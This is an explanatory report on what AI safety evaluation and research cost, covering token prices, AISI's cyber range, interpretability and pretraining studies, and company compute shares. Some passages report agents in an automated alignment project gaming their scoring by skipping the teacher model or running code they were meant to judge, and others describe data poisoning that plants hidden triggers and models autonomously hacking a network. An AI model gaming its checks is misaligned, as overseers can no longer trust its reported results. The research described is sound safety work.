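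An evaluator can easily lose the discount. Franzen reports that Anthropic stores the text for five minutes at the $10 rate and for an hour at $16. If an agent starts a program that runs for longer than the storage lasts, the evaluator pays for the whole session again at the higher rate. OpenAI also charges more for long sessions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's price page for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, lists double the usual input price and one and a half times the usual output price for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. OpenAI offers half price for requests sent in batches, which is useful for a static question set but much less so for an agent that must see each reply before taking its next step.

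Actual costs are also lower because many attempts end early, when the agent succeeds or gives up. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, a thousand attempts would cost $10,000. AISI used older models at other prices, so this isn't a forecast for Claude Fable 5.2, but it shows that an evaluator can end up paying far less than the full-price figure of $416,000. An evaluator applying for a grant has to choose a figure between $10,000 and $416,000 before running any tests.

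Evaluators who can pay for the tokens may still have to wait, because OpenAI limits how many tokens a customer may use per minute and raises the limit as the customer spends more. For GPT-6 Astra, the lowest paid tier allows 500,000 tokens a minute. If repeated text counts towards the limit, 50 billion tokens would take 69 days on that tier and about 21 hours on the highest.

### Falling token prices, rising test bills

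The cost of a test is the price per token times the number of tokens. If the price halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, the bill goes up by half. Something like this has happened since reasoning models appeared. In 2025, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis ran two models through the same seven benchmarks and paid $109 for GPT-4o and $2,767 for o1, a reasoning model. The o1 model used eight times as many tokens, at about three times the average price per token.

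*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured how the cost of running AI benchmarks changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated costs by multiplying the number of tokens models used by the lowest price available at each date, for three benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics and software. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The cost of running the frontier models at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The estimate for the software benchmark is shaky because it rests on only 21 prices, but the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period.

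The pattern continued in 2026. In September, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported Artificial Analysis's finding that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of repeated text by 75%. The same month, Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (max)* put the cost of testing that model at $3,013, or $1.67 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 has lower token prices but cost Artificial Analysis $26.54 per task in November. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between September and November, so the sixteenfold difference from GPT-6 Astra reflects both a model that generates more text and different tasks.

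Because of these two trends, an evaluator with a fixed budget can afford more testing of last year's models over time, but may be able to afford less of this year's.

### Is evaluation unaffordable?

Evaluation is cheap compared with training. Sixty days of pre-training on 50,000 H100s would cost $236 million. The full-price evaluation budget of $416,000 is less than 0.2% of that, and the discounted budget is about 0.02%. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to test it, and it pays for its own chips rather than the retail price of tokens.

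Some expensive evaluations also waste money. On a web-browsing test in HAL, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. Kapoor and colleagues found that telling a model to reason harder reduced its accuracy in most of their runs. Franzen recently reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on a coding test at its "High" setting and $44.70 at "Max", where it scored lower than at the level just below Max.

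This is consistent with AISI's finding that success on cyber tasks rises with the token budget, because AISI gave the same agent more tokens, while HAL compared different agents. But evaluators usually have to pay to try several setups before they can tell which is best. One group spent $22,000 comparing agent setups and found that the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, provides the best evidence that serious tests can be cheap. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. If the average run cost about as much as the median successful one, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost roughly $2,000, less than many universities pay to send a student to a conference.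 AISI learned from these runs that the model could break into a hardened network without help, which supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the model's cyber abilities.

The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A fairer test might have taken longer and cost more. The price also covers only the use of the model. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If four engineers on $150,000 a year had worked on it throughout, their pay would have been $250,000, or nearly 1,500 times the cost of the median run.

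Evaluators also have to keep replacing their tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as one of a series that AISI has built since April, when a model first completed The Last Ones. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests to its index, upgraded three and removed three others, nine months after the previous major version. Private test questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. Keeping them private stops developers from training on them, but evaluators then cannot easily share the cost of writing new ones with everyone who uses the test.

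The cost also grows with the number of models tested. An evaluator who spent the discounted $54,200 budget on each of six model releases a year would pay about $325,000. Doing so for each of five areas of risk, such as hacking and biology, would bring the total to about $1.6 million. These figures exclude variations that matter for safety, like testing each model with and without its safeguards or at each of the five reasoning levels that GPT-6 Astra offers.

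Hugging Face says that academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists who evaluate models now run out of money before they run into technical obstacles. This is convincing for academics and journalists. A university group can usually find $10,000 for one PaperBench run, but a study that a journal might publish, comparing six models with three runs each, costs more than $150,000. Some groups get by on credits donated by a developer. The claim is weaker for a well-funded government body, at least for cyber tests. A run costs AISI $168, so it is more likely to run short of hard tests or time than money. It had pre-release access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and a 42.6-hour run, which was typical of the earlier model, would have taken up nearly half of that time.

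### Expensive to find, cheap to use

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier estimates that evaluating new abilities thoroughly and in time might cost millions of dollars a year. A new ability tends to show up first in the most expensive models, and often only when they have a large budget for each task, so finding it at that point takes many costly runs. Evaluators would save a great deal of money by waiting for prices to fall, but Cottier argues against waiting because the price of using an ability drops quickly once it exists, and far more people can then afford it.

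Cottier estimates that the price per token falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of only 5 to 10, partly because they also count the additional tokens that recent models use. Even at their rate, an attack that costs $10,000 per success today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year and $100 to $400 in two. An evaluator who waited two years would save up to 99% of the cost, but by then almost any criminal could afford the attack.

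Zero Energy reports that the median cost of breaking in fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The drop was partly due to greater skill and partly because OpenAI cut the price of repeated text by 60%. Attackers benefit as much from a price cut as from greater skill, provided they can get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

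The argument is weaker for abilities that already show up in cheap runs, because a small test finds them early enough. Finding an ability early is also worth much less if the developer would release the model anyway and nobody would use the extra months to repair vulnerable systems.

### Sharing results

Much of the money spent on evaluation goes to tests that someone has already run. A developer pays to run a benchmark, an academic group pays to reproduce part of it, and an auditor and a journalist may each pay to test the same model again. They can rarely reuse one another's work because most evaluators publish only a final score. Hugging Face proposes that evaluators publish the full record of each run in a common format. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever provides such a format, along with software that converts records from widely used testing tools, including AISI's Inspect.

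Full records can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in a score. By reading the logs of their own runs, the HAL team found that one agent setup for τ-bench had leaked test data, and removed it. They also found that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. Paying for more runs would have made the scores more precise without correcting this error. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the cost of each test as well, so that readers can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more spending.

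Hugging Face suggests that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This looks optimistic for agent tests, because using every result twice halves the cost, and filtering the tasks already saves at least that much. The claim is more plausible for tests that train models, where shortening saves almost nothing.

Test records are hardest to share for the tests that matter most to safety. Someone could learn how to attack a real network from a full record of a successful attack on a simulated one, and publishing records of private tasks reveals the questions. Evaluators could share these records privately with each other. But a group that relies on another's runs to save money loses an independent check, so someone still has to pay to repeat at least a sample of the runs.

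## Which safety research needs large amounts of compute, and which does not?

Safety research needs large amounts of compute when researchers train a model from scratch or record what happens in every layer of a large one. Most other kinds need far less. A researcher who tests a model's behaviour through an API pays only for tokens, and one who works on theory or policy may need no more than a laptop. Researchers can now also use compute to run AI agents that do some of the research.

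### Looking inside large models

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model reaches its answers. They study its activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Those numbers usually mix many concepts together. To separate them, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns the list of activations for one token, x, into a far longer list, f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from the longer list. Training minimizes

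‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt version, ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero, and λ sets the penalty for each of them. If the method works, many of the entries stand for something a person can recognize, such as the language of fraudulent emails.

Training a single autoencoder does not take much compute. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. One with 131,000 entries took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight TPUv3 chips, an old Google design. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, would take about a day.

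Training a complete set was expensive. Researchers need autoencoders for every layer to trace a computation from one layer to the next, so the team trained them at three places in each layer of two models, in several sizes and with different sparsity penalties. It released over 2,000 autoencoders and used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. If an H100 achieves 40% of its rated speed, a fifth of that is about 44,000 H100-hours, or $144,000 at the September price of $3.28 an hour.

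The team also saved the activations to disk so that it could train many autoencoders on the same data. For each token, one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model produces 3,584 four-byte numbers, which adds up to about 115 terabytes over 8 billion tokens. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once.

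Google owns its disks, but an outsider who rents both storage and compute may spend less by regenerating the data than by storing it. Cloud storage often costs around $20 per terabyte per month, so the 115 terabytes would cost $2,300 a month. Running 8 billion tokens through the model again takes about 100 H100-hours, or $330. A university group would therefore save money by regenerating the data for each training run, unless it planned about seven or more runs a month.

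Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the work to all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. At $20 per terabyte per month, the storage alone would cost an outsider $2.2 million a month. According to the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the project covered ten models, a basic and a chat version of each of the five sizes, with four variants of autoencoder at each of three places in every layer. Larger models cost more because they have more layers and longer lists of activations.

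Other researchers don't have to repeat this work, because Google published the results for anyone to download. They still need a good deal of compute to trace how a large model combines its concepts, and the post suggests using the smaller autoencoders, with 16,000 entries rather than 262,000, to reduce the amount. It also says the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (sparse autoencoders). So the amount of compute Google used shows how much this method requires, but it is a poor argument for giving outsiders the same amount to repeat the work.

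### Training models from scratch

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to pre-train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers who study how training shapes a model's behaviour usually have to pay this several times, because they need models that differ in one respect and are otherwise the same.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves worse if its training text contains many descriptions of AIs behaving badly. It compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text, and a second version on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained with added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AIs in high-stakes situations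 misbehaving in one version and behaving well in the other. The version trained on misbehaviour is a model organism, meaning a model that safety researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.

Each run used about 20,000 H100-hours, which would cost $65,600 at the September price. The formula gives 2.3 × 10²² operations, which is consistent with those hours if the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, would take a hundred times as much compute, or 2 million H100-hours, and cost $6.6 million per run.

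The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs chose it 51% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time.

Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs from different random starting points. Three runs of all four versions would have taken 240,000 H100-hours and cost about $787,000. Their error bars therefore show how much the answers change when the questions are reworded, but not how much they would change if the same model were trained again. The 36-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point rise is less certain, and it disappeared on a second set of questions for which the team had generated no matching documents. The team relied on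 donated computing time, some of it on the Isambard supercomputer in Bristol.

They also had to choose between more models and better ones, and chose several small models so that they could compare more kinds of training data. They accepted that none of these models could use tools or carry out long tasks, which is why the study relies on two-option questions. These questions can show what a model is inclined to choose, but not whether a capable agent would act that way over several hours of work.

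One of their results could make later studies much cheaper. The team also took a model that had finished its basic training and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Based on the token count, that takes about 36 H100-hours, or $120. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, models given the good examples at the end chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for those that had seen them throughout. Anyone with a published model to start from can now try variations at a small fraction of the original cost, although finding out that the short version works nearly as well required paying for the full runs.

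Adding the bad examples late may also be the better way to make flawed models. The model that had read about misbehaving AIs throughout its training behaved better than the baseline after assistant training, so the flaw that cost $65,600 to create did not last. Some of the versions that received the bad examples later kept their flaws.

### Repeating a company's result

Compute may be the smallest obstacle for an outsider who wants to check a company's claim that its model is safe. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to check typical claims. To check that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests, for example, she needs the requests, the exact version of the model and the rules for grading its replies. The test might then cost a few dollars in tokens, but companies often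 withhold the requests and the instructions they gave to graders.

A claim that a training method reduced toxic output by 80% is hard to check. A researcher would need the model as it was before that training, the training settings, and the reward model, which is a second model that scores replies during training. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that companies almost never release the reward model. The researcher would need a large number of GPUs only once she had all three.

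They use Anthropic's Mythos Preview to show that the problem persists even when a company is unusually open. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI tested the model independently, but key sections of the risk assessment remain redacted. They propose that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, let a confidential panel examine material too dangerous to publish. If even the panel cannot see the material, authors could still mention a claim that depends on it but could not use that claim to argue that a model is safe to release.

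In 2023, OpenAI researchers proposed a test called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Outsiders can try this method on open models without access to OpenAI's own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues rebuilt it and other earlier methods on two open-weight Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Each round of fine-tuning took less than two hours. Such work shows whether a method works on small models, but not whether OpenAI's original results were right.

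### When compute buys research labour

Wen and colleagues, who did the work partly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, first rebuilt the earlier methods. Their main question was whether AI agents could find better ones.

The problem resembles one that people may face with very capable AI, which is how to train a system that is better at the task than its supervisors are. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

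PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, working in separate workspaces and sharing findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

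That is a lot of progress for the money, though the comparison somewhat overstates how well the agents did. They could submit answers for scoring without limit, so their methods may have been partly fitted to the test. Some agents also cheated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one that found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers detected these entries and disqualified them. When they applied the best method to other subjects, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and lowered performance on coding.

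People still had a good deal to do. When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, so the researchers gave each one a different direction to explore. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but the time experiments take limits this speedup. If an idea builds on the result of a two-hour training run, no number of agents can test it until that run finishes. The project was cheap because its models were small. Training a model like those of Tice and colleagues from scratch to test a single idea would have cost more than three times as much as the whole project.

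AI companies already use agents on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, a year's use would cost $624,000 over 260 working days or $876,000 over 365 days. Either amount is more than an entire small grant for core computer-science research from the US National Science Foundation, which in the early 2020s capped these grants at $600,000 for up to three years, including pay for students and staff.

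The yearly sum is only a snapshot. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson estimates how fast the spending has recently grown. At that pace, a figure for October would be far too low by the end of the year. However, OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and the figure covers its researchers in general, not just safety researchers.

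It also measures what researchers use, not what they get out of it. METR (2026) notes that accurately comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI in an experiment is very difficult, and that some of the available estimates come from the researchers themselves. The gap in spending between OpenAI and a university is therefore clear, but nobody can yet tell how large a gap in discoveries results from it. A university group could pay for a project like the one with nine agents for the price of seven and a half days of a median OpenAI researcher's AI use, but it could not afford to work that way all year.

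### Research that needs little compute

Much safety research involves no model training. The paper by Vishwarupe and colleagues, for example, argues for new rules at a conference and needed no experiments. Behavioural tests are often cheap. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety and asked each in eight formats, for a total of about 33,400 short prompts. At 300 tokens per prompt, running them all on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $80, plus a few dollars for one-word answers.

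The table lists the projects in order of cost. Most of the dollar figures are estimates of what an outsider would pay, based on the September price for chips and $20 per terabyte per month for storage.

| Work | Compute or storage | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | 110 petabytes stored, over 1 trillion parameters trained | $2.2 million per month of storage, plus chips |
| Gemma Scope | over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, 20 pebibytes stored | $144,000 for chips, plus $450,000 per month of storage |
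| One model in *Alignment Pretraining* | 20,000 H100-hours | $65,600 |
| Nine agents working on weak-to-strong supervision | 800 agent-hours and many short training runs | $18,000 |
| One successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network (median) | 15.4 hours of GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
| Changing a finished model's behaviour with a billion more tokens | about 36 H100-hours | $120 |
| 4,174 behavioural questions in eight formats | about 10 million tokens | under $100 |

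A funder with $65,600 could therefore pay for one pre-training run or for more than 500 short runs that start from a finished model. For many questions, a student would learn more from the short runs, because they can change one thing at a time, repeat each run with several random seeds and drop ideas that fail.

Theoretical work has traditionally needed the least compute of any safety research. That may change, because theorists who use AI agents to search for proofs have to pay for the tokens.

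### Do findings from small models carry over?

The case for research that uses little compute depends heavily on whether results from small models also hold for large ones. The project with nine agents tested this directly. The researchers applied one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small Qwen models, to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

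This test covered one method on one model, so it isn't conclusive. Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical post shows others scored higher, and nobody reports testing those on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, because they only asked it to choose between A and B without any reasoning. They also think the agents tend to find ideas that exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. If so, searches on small models, which take little compute, will keep producing methods that need to be checked on a large one.

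METR raises a similar doubt about tests of whether agents can do AI research. It writes that agents could plausibly find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that companies use at the frontier.

Some findings do hold across model sizes. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A group that had only enough compute for the smallest model would have found the right number, but couldn't have known that it stays the same for larger models. Many people had expected it to grow with the amount of training text. Tice and colleagues now face a similar uncertainty. Earlier work suggests that pre-training has more influence in bigger models, but they don't know how their own method would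 behave in a model many times larger.

Researchers also cannot use small models to study behaviours that those models cannot produce. Faking good behaviour to avoid retraining is one of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were not capable enough to do it.

All this suggests that researchers could develop ideas on small models, discard most of them, and test the rest on a large one. Outside groups would then need large machines only occasionally. They may also need a company's help with the large-model tests, since the models that matter most are closed.

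### Are people scarcer than chips?

Wen and colleagues write that "today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers" and say they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If that is true in general, money for compute might do more good if spent on researchers' salaries. But their group has access to Anthropic's resources, and people with plenty of compute will notice other shortages first.

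Evidence from elsewhere gives some support to both sides, though it is old for this field. *The Main Resource Is the Human*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, reports a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. More of them put talent first than put compute first. Around the same time, a group of AI governance experts giving evidence to the UK government's *Future of compute review* described a large gap between academia and industry, and substantial unmet demand for compute among academics.

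These findings can be reconciled. Researchers choose projects that fit the machines they have, and those who have never had a thousand GPUs may not think of them as what is missing. In a survey published in late 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University asked 50 academics at 35 institutions more directly about hardware, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. The same team showed that four GPUs can train a model with a billion parameters in 18 days, which is feasible for a university group. Training one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* on four H100s would take nearly seven months.

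None of these surveys singled out safety researchers, and all of them predate agents that can run a research project for days. Agents make the choice between people and chips less clear, because $18,000 of compute can now replace some of the people, but only where a computer can score progress. Anthropic says that most alignment problems are much harder to score, and expects the shortage to shift from people with ideas to people who can design sound tests and judge the results.

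Compute and experienced researchers are therefore more useful together. A group that received only the $18,000 might also have reached a score of 0.97, but it would have needed someone to read the logs to know how much of that came from cheating. Some funders, including AISI through its Alignment Project, offer both grants and computing time.

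## How much of its compute should an AI company spend on safety?

An AI company uses its chips to serve customers, build more capable models (capability research) and do safety research. A chip running a safety experiment cannot also serve customers or train the next model, so giving more compute to safety reduces revenue or slows capability research. Spare chips would ease the conflict, but there seem to be few. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

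According to estimates collected by Gan, about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 27% in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for research, model development, internal use and free users. These totals include some safety work but don't show how much.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

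In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounds, because it applied to a fixed amount of compute while the company was growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year and gave the team 20 of them every year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If its compute grew at that pace, the 20 units would be 20% of the total in the first year, 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth. OpenAI may instead have meant 5% a year for four years. According to Quartz, one person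 said the company never made this clear.

The team doesn't seem to have received even the smaller amount. In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs, and that its compute never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the figure at 1% to 2% in a 2026 article, on the company's oldest hardware. If OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over four years, the team would have received very roughly 3% to 5% of the company's compute during the ten months it lasted, so 1% to 2% falls short unless OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later. However, Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI later described the pledge as one to AI safety, without tying it to this team. On that reading, compute for other safety teams would also count.

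Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded it into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August several other researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, who had led the 2023 study of weak-to-strong supervision (Fortune, 2024). Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge, because it published neither the amount of compute it had secured nor a timetable for handing it over.

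### What companies spend now

The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that AI-driven research used about 12%. If research and development took between half and three quarters of all Anthropic's compute, safety work used about 3% to 4.5% of the total.

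That is still a lot of compute. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was close to $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $770 million a week. Safety work would then have used $23 million to $35 million of compute in that week. $23 million would pay for 350 pre-training runs like those of Tice and colleagues, at $65,600 each.

The 6% is a rough estimate, based on best-effort labels for a single week. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautions that the share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. That caution is fair for much of the field, since many useful experiments cost a few hundred dollars. It is less convincing for tests on the largest models and for safety research done by AI agents, which could use far more compute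 than they get now. A share of compute also leaves out other sacrifices a company makes for safety, such as delayed releases, which Anthropic's registration statement mentions.

Companies could also raise their figures by counting more things as safety. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and announced that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its compute needs. A job that used to take 100 units of compute would then take 120, and monitoring would be a sixth of the total. Monitoring helps a company catch misbehaviour in the models it already has, but it is not research into making later models safer. If the rules counted monitoring as safety, a company that monitored all its work this way could meet a 15% safety minimum without doing any safety research.

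### Proposals for a minimum

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many co-authors called for spending at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries, so a company could meet this target by hiring people who use little compute.

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes minimums for how AI companies use their compute. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. In its example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, though they could also donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits. Capability research would get the remaining 5%, at most a tenth of its share at OpenAI in 2025. The group would start the safety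 minimum at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of that compute for capability research, and raise it once the rules worked.

The high customer minimum is meant to slow capability research while letting companies keep earning money. But the AI Futures Project sees a drawback in fixed shares, because most of the extra time they gain comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather companies slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help more with safety research. For the long term, it prefers a limit on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors.

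The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes waiting for evidence of danger. Policymakers would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers or to work that makes such research safer. Companies would lose less this way if the danger never appeared, but someone would have to notice in time that a company had crossed a threshold.

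The percentages refer to different totals, so they can't be compared directly.

| Figure | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Bengio, Hinton and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third | Research and development budgets, including ethical use |
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | About 6% | Research and development compute in one week |
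| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 5%, rising to 25% | All compute |

Anthropic's 6% is below the 5% starting minimum when converted to a share of all compute. The company would need roughly six to eight times as much safety compute to reach 25%.

### A model of the trade-off

None of these proposals derives its percentage from a calculation of costs and benefits. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, attempts such a calculation for a single company during a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed it lasts 18 months. The company divides its compute so that

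x + s + i = 1

where x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers (for inference). At full speed they are 50%, 5% and 45%. Adding ten points to s means taking ten points from x, from i or from both.

The pace of capability research depends on the square root of its compute:

pace = φ × √(x × K)

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period as better models speed up the work. If the company halves x, research runs at √½, or about 71%, of its former speed. One reason to expect a slowdown of less than half is that researchers with fewer chips would drop their least promising experiments first. Halving x for the whole period delays the finish by only 4.1 months, from month 18 to month 22.1, because the slower company has more chips by the time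 it reaches the later stages.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula, in which progress depends on research compute to the power 0.45 and labour to the power 0.55. Halving compute would then slow progress to 73% of its former pace. But this assumes that labour stays the same, and AI agents that do research also need chips. If halving compute also halved labour, the pace would fall by half.

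Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. Compared with a 5% share, the company learns at the rate

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the company's learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from models already in use. Doubling the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. With a 5% share, the danger halves about every eight months as the company learns, compared with about every six months at 14.8%.

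Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get H. The probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Taking compute for safety from customer service capacity doesn't delay progress, but customers get less service. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability but also exposes people to the risks at each level for longer. With Gan's figures, the extra time for safety knowledge matters more than the longer exposure, and a percentage point of compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

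Customers also lose when capability research slows, because better models reach them later. They may lose more at the end of the period, when capability research stops and its chips become free. If those chips can serve customers immediately, each month of delay does a lot of harm, and it is better to take safety compute from customers than from capability research. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, delay matters little, and it is better to take the compute from capability research. The two options are equally harmful when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the period ends.

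Other assumptions can reverse the answer. Taking compute from capability research is better if that research already uses more than 64% of total compute, because each percentage point taken then delays it less. It is also better if the company needs a lot of compute for safety, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have little left. Taking compute from customers is better if the pace of research depends strongly on compute, as it might once AI agents do most of the labour.

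Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research to free compute for safety, because at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. At OpenAI's 2025 share of about half, taking compute from customers would be cheaper, if safety teams could use the freed chips. Gan's model is therefore more useful for identifying what companies should disclose than for deciding whether the compute should come from research or from customers.

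### From 75% to 51%

In Gan's main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the value of their service during the takeoff period. That is enough to raise the share of compute used for safety from 5% to a constant 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using the extra safety compute early instead lowers the probability to 51%. The company then starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and returns to 5% by the time it is halfway to the final level of capability. Early safety work helps more because the knowledge it produces protects against nearly all the later danger, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

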